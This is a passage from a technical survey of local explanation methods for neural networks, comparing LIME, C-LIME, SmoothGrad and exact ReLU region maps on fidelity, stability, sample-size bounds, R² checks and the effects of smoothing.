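The proof compares the two errors on copies z that have the same score as x under the explanation. Anchoring means w·z equals f(x) on these copies, so the two squared differences are identical there. The relevance error is therefore at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of drawing such a copy. A copy has the same score as x whenever none of the k features flips, which happens with probability at least (1 + e^(−κ))^(−k).

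With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 at κ = 1, where each feature flips 27% of the time, and 1.3 at κ = 3, where each flips 5% of the time. The bound works in only one direction, so an explanation with a large fidelity error may still have a small relevance error.

Koriche and colleagues estimate the fidelity error by sampling and minimise it in two ways. Mixed-integer programming finds the best explanation for the samples but can take exponential time. Iterative hard thresholding, which is much faster, repeatedly improves the weights, keeps at most k of them and restores the anchoring condition.

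Both guarantees are loose. For five features out of 100, an error margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theory requires about 2.9 million samples, but Koriche and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. The fast method's bound multiplies the best achievable fidelity error by 1 + 81k·cosh²(κ/2), which is about 965 for five features at κ = 2. Since the relevance error cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if a nearly perfect explanation exists.

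In Koriche and colleagues' experiments on classification and regression, both methods had consistently lower relevance errors than LIME. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its not having to match the prediction at x. MAPLE used more features than the limit allowed. Their framework is designed to optimise relevance, so its advantage on that measure is as unsurprising as C-LIME's advantage at its own width.

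The relevance error is also a weak check on the weights. Suppose both features of an input are +1 and the model outputs 0.8. The weights (0.5, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.1) both add up to 0.8. Under either pair, a copy scores 0.8 only if neither feature has flipped, so both explanations select the same copies and have the same relevance error, even though they give the second feature weights of opposite sign. Only the fidelity error can distinguish them, and it depends on how the model behaves when the features flip.

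## Which explanation is more stable

Computing the exact map repeatedly for the same prediction gives the same weights, while repeated runs of LIME usually give different ones. But when the input changes slightly, the exact weights may change abruptly, while C-LIME's weights change gradually.

Here, rerun stability means that the weights change little when the method is repeated on the same input, and input stability means that they change little when the input changes slightly. The literature often treats the two as one problem. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review of LIME variants, lists a single "stability issue" that covers repeated runs, sampling, small changes in the input and changes to the model. The word "consistency" is also used in more than one way. Chu and colleagues use it for similar inputs getting similar explanations, while *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026)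 uses it for agreement between LIME runs on the same image.

The running example shows both. The table compares the exact weights at 0.9 and 1.1 with the weights C-LIME would give with unlimited samples. The last column gives the standard error (the typical size of the random error) of C-LIME's weight at 0.9 with 1,000 samples.

| Explanation | Weight at 0.9 | Weight at 1.1 | Change | Standard error |
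|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact region map | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.000 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.1 | 0.68 | −0.68 | 1.37 | 0.028 |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.30 | 0.029 |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.11 | 0.022 |

The exact map is the same on every rerun, but between these two inputs it changes as much as possible for a network whose slopes lie between −1 and 1. It would not change at all between 0.2 and 0.8. Widening C-LIME's neighbourhood steadily reduces the change between the two inputs, but does not steadily reduce the random error. That error is zero when all the samples share a region and otherwise depends on how badly a straight line fits.

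A standard error of 0.03 matters more when the weight is small. At σ = 0.5, the weight at 0.9 is about four standard errors above zero, so a rerun would almost never reverse its sign. With 50 samples, the standard error is 0.13, and roughly one run in six would give a negative weight. At σ = 0.73, the averaged slope is zero, so positive and negative weights are equally likely however many samples the user draws.

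Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same weights every time, but this hides the random error in those weights without reducing it, and another seed would produce a different error.

The smooth change in the table is also specific to C-LIME. With unlimited samples, LIME's default for tabular data gives weights that are constant within each bin and jump at the bin edges. In the earlier linear model with four bins, the weight jumps from −3.33 to +3.33 at zero, while the exact map does not change.

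### A limit on how fast the averaged weights change

Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the weights of C-LIME and SmoothGrad can change when both have unlimited samples. Let G be the greatest length of the model's gradient anywhere. Their Theorem 2 states that moving the input by a distance t changes the averaged weights by at most

G·t / (2σ).

The constant in this bound is too small. In the running example G is 1, so for σ = 0.5 and a move of 0.2 the bound is 0.2, but the weight changes by 0.295. The function f(x) = |x|, which a ReLU network computes as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), is a simpler counterexample. Its averaged slope changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.5/σ.

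The error is a lost factor of 2 in the proof. Let p and q be the Gaussian densities of the samples around the two inputs. Since no gradient is longer than G, the two average gradients differ by at most

G · ∫ |p(a) − q(a)| da.

The proof replaces this integral with the total variation distance between p and q, which is only half the integral. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most t/(2σ), so the integral is at most t/σ. The corrected bound is therefore G·t/σ, or 0.4 in the example.

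A direct calculation gives a slightly better constant. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that averaging a function with values between −1 and 1 over Gaussian noise of width 1 gives a function with slope at most √(2/π), or about 0.80. The same argument applied to gradients gives a bound of 0.80·G·t/σ, which is 0.319 in the example. The function |x| reaches this rate at zero, so no smaller constant works for every model.

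The printed bound holds for a model with one feature whose slope never changes sign. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) derives a limit of r/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40·r/σ, on how fast the average of a quantity with range r can change. Slopes between 0 and G have a range of G, which keeps the rate below G/(2σ). Slopes between −G and G have a range of 2G, which doubles the limit to about 0.80·G/σ.

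The corrected bound still doesn't depend on the number of features. The exact map cannot have such a bound, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. But the corrected bound is informative only for moves shorter than about 2.5σ, because beyond that it exceeds 2G, the most that any two averages of these gradients can differ.

Someone who can only query the model doesn't know G, but the covariance formula for C-LIME gives another limit that doesn't require it. This limit is 0.48·r·t/σ², where r is the range of the model's outputs, which is at most 1 for a probability. It also applies to random forests and other models whose outputs jump, though it grows faster as the neighbourhood narrows.

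Agarwal and colleagues also tested input stability on their three classification tasks. For each test input, they drew ten neighbours by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, explained all eleven inputs at σ = 1, and recorded the largest difference between the original's explanation and a neighbour's. The average of these largest differences fell towards zero as the number of perturbed copies rose. SmoothGrad's average levelled off at about 200 copies, sooner than C-LIME's and at a lower value.

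Their test mixes the two kinds of stability, because each explanation has its own sampling error. This probably explains why narrower neighbourhoods needed fewer copies to reach small differences, although the theorem allows faster change at small σ. The networks used smooth activation functions and were close to linear over a narrow neighbourhood, which leaves little sampling error.

### How many samples a repeatable explanation needs

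For SmoothGrad, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the weights come within a distance ε of their limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of samples is at least

C · (G/ε)² · ln(d/δ),

where d is the number of features and C is an unspecified constant. For C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, their sufficient number is

C · d · ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. With ten features, G = 1, ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and ‖x‖ = 1, the factors in front of the logarithm are 100 for SmoothGrad and 64,000 for C-LIME, leaving out the constants.

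C-LIME needs more samples because each one gives it a single output value, whereas a gradient contains the slope for every feature. From many such values, C-LIME must estimate how much of the variation each feature caused. While it estimates one weight, the nonlinear effects of all the other features act as noise.

Suppose a model adds up d copies of the running example, one for each feature, and every feature is at 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the standard error of each SmoothGrad weight is 0.03 for any d. C-LIME's is also 0.03 with one feature, but it rises to 0.06 with ten and about 0.19 with 100. If the model were linear across the neighbourhood, both methods would have no error.

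The formula for C-LIME overstates the number of samples needed. The true number cannot depend on ‖x‖, because a fit with a constant term gives the same weights wherever the user places the origin. Yet if the user moves the origin to the input, ‖x‖ becomes zero and the formula requires infinitely many samples. The formula includes ‖x‖ because the proof uses the least-squares formula for a line without a constant term.

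The formula also grows without limit as σ shrinks, whereas in the experiments narrower neighbourhoods needed fewer samples. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the worst-case steps in their proof cause this mismatch. The theorem also assumes only that the outputs are bounded, so it has to cover models whose output jumps right beside the input. A ReLU network's output is continuous, and the error disappears once all the samples fall in the same linear region.

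The corresponding result for images is looser still. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME without a penalty settles down once the number of samples passes a threshold proportional to

d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) / ε²,

times a logarithm, where d is now the number of superpixels and ν the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. They acknowledge that the result gives poor control when d is large or ν is small. The theorem guarantees that the weights converge, but nobody could use it to choose a sample size.

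Koriche and colleagues' requirement for sparse explanations is much milder, growing only with the logarithm of the number of features. Meeting it limits the explanation's error, but not how much its weights vary between runs. If two sets of features fit almost equally well, two runs can both satisfy the guarantee and still select different features.

### Early tests with small input changes

In 2018 the evidence on input stability went against LIME. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, searched a ball of radius 0.1 around each input for the point that maximised

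(change in the explanation) / (change in the input).

They used random forests for the tables and a convolutional network for handwritten digits. On 100 digit images, small changes to the images affected the explanations from every method they tried, and LIME's explanations were affected most. They concluded that methods that only query the model are more prone to instability than methods that use gradients.

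C-LIME's theory supports the opposite conclusion, since this ratio has an upper limit for C-LIME's averaged weights but not for the exact map. The conclusions differ partly because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME for images, which works with superpixels. They attribute its sensitivity to its sparse, patch-based explanations.

Sampling error can also inflate the ratio. In the running example at σ = 0.5, two independent runs with 1,000 samples typically differ by about 0.04 even at the same input. If the second input is 0.001 away, that difference alone gives a ratio of 40, although the averaged slope changes at a rate of only 1.4. A search for the largest ratio will tend to find such pairs unless both explanations use the same random perturbations. The search for gradient methods tried only 200 points per input, so it could easily have missed the sharpest boundaries.

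Gradients also did badly in their tests. A barely visible change to one photograph of a bull mastiff moved the network's probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested the stability of explanations on 512 photographs that the image network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a barely visible change. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation altered it far more than random ones did, without changing the predicted class. Integrated gradients were the hardest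 to disrupt.

The plain gradient that Ghorbani and colleagues tested is the gradient of a logit, so for a ReLU network it consists of the exact map's weights, with the signs removed and the sizes rescaled. These weights are constant within a region, but designing the disruptive changes requires measuring how the explanation varies with small changes in the input. They therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation while designing each change, then applied the result to the original network.

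They attribute the difference between the two maps to the network rather than the explanation methods. The gradient is correct at both inputs, but the network behaves differently at each. By this reasoning, an explanation that stayed the same would leave out a real change in the network's behaviour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explanation should stay the same depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model by tracing an output back to its inputs may want every quirk included, but someone trying to learn about the phenomenon that the model predicts needs features that matter throughout the neighbourhood, and might reasonably want the explanation to be more stable than the model.

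Exact maps did better in the nearest-neighbour tests of OpenBox and OpenAPI because many neighbours shared a region or had similar weights, so those tests do not contradict these results. Grouping regions reduces the number of boundaries but does not remove them all, and Cheng and colleagues expect inputs to switch groups more easily as the number of groups in REALM increases.

### Reducing the variation between runs

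The simplest way to improve rerun stability is to draw more samples, since quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard error. *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) addresses the difficulty of knowing when to stop. This method is unrelated to the S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues, which fades superpixels.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang study how LIME selects features. The Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with whatever the current fit leaves unexplained. If the top two candidates have similar correlations, a new set of samples can reverse their order, and every later choice may change as well. S-LIME therefore tests the gap between the two correlations. By the central limit theorem, the gap in a repeat run would differ from the observed gap by a roughly Gaussian amount, whose variance S-LIME can estimate from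 the samples.

If the observed gap is large enough for a repeat run to agree with the chosen probability, S-LIME accepts the feature and moves on. Otherwise it increases the number of samples from n to

n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Z_α is the number of standard errors that the user requires, and Z_p is the number that the current gap amounts to. If the user requires 1.645, for 95% confidence, and the gap is only 0.5, the next round needs about 11 times as many samples. When two features matter equally, no number is enough, so the program has a maximum.

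They ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on the same prediction and compared the selected features using the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. For the single top feature, this is the share of pairs of runs that agree. The first model was a random forest of 500 trees for diagnosing breast cancer. The second was a recurrent neural network for predicting sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 hours).

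| Model | Top feature, LIME | Top feature, S-LIME | Top five, LIME | Top five, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, first patient | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, second patient | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

LIME used 1,000 samples in every run, while S-LIME could draw up to 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis. The comparison therefore shows that 1,000 samples were too few, but it doesn't show that S-LIME would beat LIME with the same number. S-LIME's advantage is that it adapts the number of samples to each prediction. However, it stabilizes only the choice of features, so their weights can still vary.

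Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to narrow kernels, which give samples such small weights that the regularization penalty dominates the fit. In 2023 they generated explanations for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the top 20 superpixels. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was only about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples. For an image with 40 superpixels, two random lists of 20 superpixels would score about 0.33. GLIME, which builds the weights into the sampling, was stable with 200 to 400 samples.

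Removing the distance weights also made LIME more stable at narrow widths, while removing the penalty helped only a little. At widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference. These results, like the collapse at narrow widths, apply to a kernel that counts hidden superpixels, not to the LIME package's default kernel.

Tan and colleagues also prove upper limits on the number of samples each method needs. The limit grows exponentially with the number of superpixels for LIME, but only polynomially for the version of GLIME that switches superpixels on and off. They interpret this as exponentially faster convergence for GLIME, but an upper limit does not prove that LIME needs that many samples.

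Another approach is to choose the perturbations more carefully. *Green LIME* (2025) replaces random sampling with methods from the design of experiments, a branch of statistics about getting the most information from a limited number of measurements. Part of the paper's case is that running LIME many times or with very large samples is manageable for one prediction but wastes energy when so many people use the tool.

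Methods can also avoid random sampling. *ITL-LIME* (2025) fits its surrogate to real data, including data from a related source. For a neural network on one dataset, its selected features had a Jaccard index of 1.00 across runs, against 0.79 for LIME. Two variants that still sample at random scored 0.91 and 0.97. D-LIME, an earlier method that uses real data, also scored 1.00. Like Re3, these methods score perfectly because they draw no new random samples, so the scores are not evidence that the weights are right.

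Recent measurements of ordinary LIME's stability vary too much to support a single conclusion. On the spam data in Barua and colleagues' 2026 test, reruns barely agreed. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) found close agreement across ten runs on each of 100 images. For the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, LIME had a Kendall's W of 0.889, on a scale from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement. Two variants that fill hidden patches with realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic perturbations did not increase stability. Every run used the same superpixels, and looking only at the strongest ones makes agreement easier.

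Stability also depends on the model being explained. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's rerun stability for two types of classifier, a neural network and boosted trees, across several datasets. LIME was often stable on different datasets for each classifier, with a correlation of only 0.43 between the two, compared with 0.88 for the paper's own method. LIME also became less stable as the recorded sequences grew longer, especially for the neural network. Longer sequences usually have more features to separate, which would increase sampling error.

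A user can check directly, with little computation, whether an explanation is stable across reruns. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) finds that its stability scores for LIME and SHAP depend little on the number of runs, although five runs gave a somewhat distorted result on one dataset. SHAP was almost deterministic on two of the datasets.

### The most stable explanation is a constant

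An explanation method that returned the same weights for every input would have perfect rerun stability and perfect input stability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a "vacuous constant explanation" gets the best possible score on their own measure of input stability, which is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input.

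A real method can come close to this by accident. By its stated formula, almost all the samples from the on/off version of GLIME at a width of 0.25 are unaltered copies of the image. Every superpixel then gets the same weight, and the top 20 depend only on how the program breaks ties, so the lists would match perfectly from run to run.

Very wide neighbourhoods have a similar effect on input stability. At σ = 10, C-LIME's weight in the running example is −0.456 at 0.9 and −0.464 at 1.1. It is also close to −0.46 at 0.5, in the middle of the region where the network's output rises.

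Yeh and colleagues therefore pair stability with a measure of error they call infidelity. To calculate it, they apply random changes to the input, use the explanation's weights to predict how much the output will change, and average the squared error of those predictions. They show that moderate smoothing can improve both measures. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports that more smoothing makes SmoothGrad's maps less sensitive to the randomness of training, a third kind of stability, but can move them further from the original gradient.

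In the running example, suppose the changes the user cares about are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The infidelity at x = 0.9 is 0.36 for the exact weight. For C-LIME's weight it is 0.25 at σ = 0.1, reaches its minimum of 0.17 at σ = 0.5, and is back up to 0.25 at σ = 10. Smoothing reduces infidelity until the neighbourhood is as wide as those changes, and further smoothing increases it.

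Even checking both stability and infidelity does not always rule out an empty explanation. A weight of zero for every input is perfectly stable, and its infidelity at a width of 0.9 is 0.173, compared with 0.169 for the best possible weight. At this width, the rises and falls in the network's output nearly cancel, so a straight line can capture almost none of the variation.

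## When averaging across regions misleads and when it informs

A weight near zero can mean that a feature hardly affects the output, or that it has large effects in opposite directions. C-LIME and SmoothGrad return an average of the exact maps' weights, which alone does not distinguish these cases. In the running example at x = 0.9, the average slope is zero at σ = 0.73, even though the network's slope is +1 or −1 at nearly 90% of the sampled points.

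### Opposite slopes

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, describe the same problem with averages over a dataset, where effects of opposite sign can cancel and make an influential feature seem to have no effect. They recommend calculating the effect of the specific change the user has in mind. Their forward marginal effect is f(x + h) − f(x), where h is the size of the change.

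When x increases by 1 from 0.9, the output falls by 0.8 (a forward marginal effect of −0.8), but C-LIME with σ = 0.5 predicts a rise of 0.12. C-LIME gets this wrong partly because it samples in both directions, and lowering x also reduces the output. A user who knows which way a feature will move has no reason to average over moves in the other direction.

The difference between two outputs doesn't show how the output changes between them, so Scholbeck and colleagues add a measure of non-linearity. They draw a straight line between the two outputs and calculate how much of the network's variation along the path the line explains. The measure is 1 for a perfect match and can be negative, because the line has to pass through both ends and may fit worse than a constant. For the step from 0.9 to 1.9 it is 0.86, so a steady fall of 0.8 is a fair description. For a step from 0 to 2 the output is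 the same at both ends, but the user can tell from the measure, which is −3, that the output rose and fell in between.

Averages can also combine features that the network never uses together. Suppose a ReLU network scores applicants by the higher of two test results, max(x₁, x₂), computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For an applicant with results of 70 and 68, the exact map's weights are 1 and 0, while C-LIME's weights with σ = 10 are 0.56 and 0.44. C-LIME's weights would be wrong for an applicant who wants to know which result produced the score. But an applicant considering a retake could learn from them that a higher second result could raise the score, which the exact map leaves out. Raising that result by 10 points would raise the score by 8.

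### How much of the variation the line explains

A user can check whether an averaged explanation describes the network's outputs without first deciding which method is better. The check is R², the share of the variance in the outputs that the fitted line explains. When every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the line's own values have variance σ²‖w‖², where w is the averaged gradient. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with its values, so

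R² = σ²‖w‖² / Var f,

where Var f is the variance of the network's output over the samples. Agarwal and colleagues do not state this formula, but it follows from their theorem that C-LIME's weights equal the averaged gradient. It also works for SmoothGrad, provided the user records the network's output at each noisy copy along with the gradient.

In the running example at x = 0.9, R² is 0.73 at σ = 0.1 but only about 0.05 at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. A user who sees 0.05 can tell that the small averaged weight describes almost none of the network's behaviour in that neighbourhood. Here the check works without the exact map or any knowledge of the regions.

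*OptiLIME* (2020) reports that LIME's R² falls steadily as the kernel widens, while its stability rises. This usually holds near the input, but not in general. In the running example, R² climbs back to 0.69 at σ = 10, because at that scale the graph is roughly flat on the left and falls on the right. The averaged slope is then −0.46, whereas at σ = 0.1 it is positive, with about the same R². Each line fits its own neighbourhood fairly well, so the user can't rely on R² to choose between neighbourhoods.

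Kernel width can change a coefficient's sign on real data too. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on the German credit data and explained its predictions with LIME at two kernel widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these were probably so close to zero that sampling error alone could have reversed them, but a user who reads signs as reasons for a decision would still have seen different reasons.

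R² also measures the fit across all features together, so a feature with a steep, constant slope can hide a poor fit to another whose slopes cancel. Adding 2x₂ to the running example, with σ = 0.5 for both features, raises R² from 0.05 to 0.93. The weight on the original feature is still 0.12, which describes it poorly. When only that feature varies, R² is 0.05 again.

Held-out samples are especially useful when there are many features. If 1,000 outputs are unrelated to 100 features, least squares still gives an R² of about 0.10 on the samples it was fitted to. *Green LIME* proposes a similar check, a normalised squared error that uses the same kernel and width as the explanation.

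### A steady trend with a zigzag on top

In the running example the exact slope is the safer guide near the input. The next network reverses the position for all but very small changes:

g(x) = x + t(x),

where t is a zigzag between −0.03 and 0.03. It rises with a slope of 3 for a distance of 0.02, then falls with a slope of −3 for the same distance, and repeats. A ReLU network can compute g over any limited range with about one hidden unit per corner. Its exact slope alternates between 4 and −2, but its output never strays more than 0.03 from x.

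Take an input in the middle of a falling stretch, where the exact slope is −2. With unlimited samples, C-LIME gives:

| σ | Averaged slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the user raises x by 0.2, the output rises by 0.2. The average at σ = 0.1 predicts this correctly, while the exact map predicts a fall of 0.4. If the user raises x by only 0.01, the output falls by 0.02, as the exact map predicts. At the intermediate scale of σ = 0.01, the samples cover about one rise and one fall, so the average describes neither the stretch nor the trend, and R² is almost zero.

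Disagreement among the sampled gradients is therefore not enough to reject their average. Agreement is enough to accept it as a description of the samples. By a standard result, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, Var f is at most σ² times the average squared length of the gradient, which gives

R² ≥ ‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖gradient‖².

If all the gradients are nearly equal, the right-hand side is close to 1 and R² must be too. In the zigzag network at σ = 0.1, the right-hand side is only 0.1 because the slopes of 4 and −2 are so different. R² is still 0.97 because the slope changes too quickly for these differences to have much effect on the output.

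The same difficulty arises when searching for an input that gives a network's best output. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) points out that a ReLU network's gradient can give the wrong direction for a step that leaves the current region, and includes an example in which a search for a minimum ends at a local maximum.

The number of regions in a neighbourhood is a poor guide to whether averaging over them is safe. An average over a thousand regions loses little if their maps are almost the same, but an average over just two can mislead if their slopes are opposite and cancel. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) compares the density of regions with a measure of effective nonlinearity that accounts for the regions' sizes and how much their maps differ. As networks grow beyond the size at which they can just fit their training data,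 their test error often falls for a second time. The paper finds that their effective nonlinearity falls too, even though larger networks can represent more complicated functions.

### Flickering gradients in real networks

The zigzag is a made-up example, and whether trained networks resemble it is an empirical question. The best-known evidence that gradients can change sharply between nearby inputs comes from untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per hidden layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

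They also proved that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between a unit and the output. The gradient sums the contributions of all paths through active units. A typical input activates half the units in a layer, but two typical inputs have only a quarter of the units active in common, so each layer halves the proportion of one input's active paths that the other also uses. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, and suitable scaling of the layers, the correlation in a residual network is roughly proportional to 1/√L.

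Balduzzi and colleagues were interested in training, where each update averages the gradients for many examples. They concluded that averaging shattered gradients is like integrating white noise and gives no clear trend. This would mean that averaging across regions misleads when explaining deep plain networks, but the analysis applies only before training, and they expected shattering to decrease as training proceeds.

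A moderate R² also does not prove a lasting trend. If a network's slopes were white noise, its output would be a random walk. A straight line fitted to evenly spread points on a stretch of random walk explains 60% of the expected variance. The line is a fair summary of that stretch, but the next stretch is as likely to go down as up.

Evidence from trained networks is mixed. OpenAPI's success with large pixel changes suggests that the maps of distant regions have much in common, but the SmoothGrad paper found derivatives that changed sharply between images that look identical. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to its own maps for this reason, but notes that it is unclear whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

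Researchers still average deliberately. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, extracts a matrix analogous to the exact map and averages it over small Gaussian perturbations of the image to remove the parts that are unstable under such changes. Transformers aren't piecewise affine, but the reasoning is the same as for the zigzag network, and there is the same risk of removing something the model depends on.

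### What smoothing removes

Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies, describes that risk more precisely. Suppose part of a network's output is a ripple, sin(ωx). Taking the gradient multiplies the ripple's height by ω, so fast ripples dominate an exact map even when they barely affect the output. Averaging over Gaussian noise of width σ multiplies the height by e^(−σ²ω²/2), which removes ripples much shorter than σ. Together the two steps give the most weight to frequencies around 1/σ. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves general versions of both effects. It also shows that, in a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, a pixel can look unimportant at one noise level and important at another.

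Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use this approach to measure what smoothing costs. They treat a smoothed explanation as the exact gradient of a different function f̃, and define the explanation gap as

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

taken over the training data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition. For SmoothGrad, f̃ is the blurred network f_σ.

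Many explanation methods have no stated f̃, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute based on how speckled the explanation looks. They average the spatial frequencies in each explanation image, weighted by power, and call the result the expected frequency. It is higher for fine speckle than for smooth patches. They measure the gap as the absolute difference between the expected frequency of the plain gradient and that of the method being tested.

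They trained convolutional networks, without skip connections or batch normalisation, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Some of these networks used ReLU and others used softplus, a version of ReLU with a rounded corner. They also tested two networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet50, a residual ReLU network, and a vision transformer. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. Grad-CAM, in the last column, makes a coarse heat map from one of a network's later layers.

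| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad's gap | Grad-CAM's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Convolutional, softplus | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 | 0.130 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad reduced the expected frequency by 27% in the plain ReLU network but by only 6% in ResNet50. The softplus network's unsmoothed gradients were less speckled than the ReLU network's smoothed ones, with no gap between the explanation and the network's own gradients. A developer who wants simple explanations could therefore train a smoother network and report its gradients unsmoothed. This doesn't help someone explaining an existing network, and it can reduce accuracy. To compare the activations fairly, the team had stopped training on Imagenette at 60% validation accuracy.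 When they removed that limit, the smoothest networks were less accurate than the ReLU networks.

Batch normalisation considerably increased the amount of fine detail in these trained networks, while skip connections had little effect on it. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the skip connection result still has to be reconciled with the earlier finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise.

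The paper's substitute for the gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. The paper lists its insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage, but a picture rotated by 180 degrees would have a gap of zero while highlighting the wrong pixels. Speckle in a picture is also different from flicker between regions. A linear classifier with scattered weights produces a speckled picture, but its gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad leaves the picture unchanged. The paper's theorem connecting the two applies to trained networks and data such as images, in which neighbouring pixels are similar, so the connection doesn't hold for every model.

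Even the original definition measures only the distance from the exact gradient. In the zigzag network at σ = 0.1, the squared difference between the exact and averaged slopes is 9 at every input away from a corner, although the averaged line explains 97% of the variance (R² = 0.97). Making the zigzag finer and steeper would increase this gap without limit while R² approached 1. A large gap means that smoothing has removed much of the gradient, and R² helps show whether the removed part mattered to the output over the chosen neighbourhood.

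### Samples far from real data

An average can also mislead because of where the samples fall, and R² will not reveal it. Suppose two features never differ by more than 0.5 in real data, and a network computes

f(x) = x₁ + 5·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5).

For every real input, the output is x₁ and the exact weights are 1 and 0. When C-LIME explains an input with x₁ = x₂ using independent noise with σ = 1, about 36% of the noisy copies have x₁ more than 0.5 above x₂, where the second term switches on. The resulting weights are 2.81 and −1.81, with an R² of 0.73. Testing the line on fresh samples would confirm that score, because they are just as unrealistic. Noise that moves the two features together would keep most copies close to real data and bring the weights back towards 1 and 0.

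*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) observes that perturbed points can be distributed very differently from real data, so a sampled explanation may mostly reflect how a model behaves on inputs it will never receive in use. That behaviour can be arbitrary because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. Scholbeck and colleagues illustrate this with a random forest trained to predict y = x² plus noise from inputs between −5 and 5. When they measured the effect of increasing x by 1, every effect calculated from a starting point above 4 depended on a prediction outside the training range, and those effects were erratic. They suggest shortening the step until the altered input is back within the data. A user who applies the exact map's formula to an unrealistic input faces the same problem.

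### Fitting the network and fitting the data

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses a linearity score to measure how closely a linear surrogate matches a network. The score is the R² of a surrogate fitted to the network's predictions across a whole dataset instead of around one input. The paper distinguishes this match from capturing the real relationship between the features and the outcome, which a high score does not establish.

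In one test, a network learned the function x·sin(x) for inputs between −4 and 4, with an R² of 0.98 against the true values. The function is symmetric around zero, so every upward slope on one side has a matching downward slope on the other, and they cancel when averaged. The linearity score was −0.01, which correctly indicates that a line is useless here.

The more troubling result involves medical insurance costs. A network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units had a linearity score of 0.92, so a linear surrogate reproduced most of its behaviour. These are the R² values against the actual costs:

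| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

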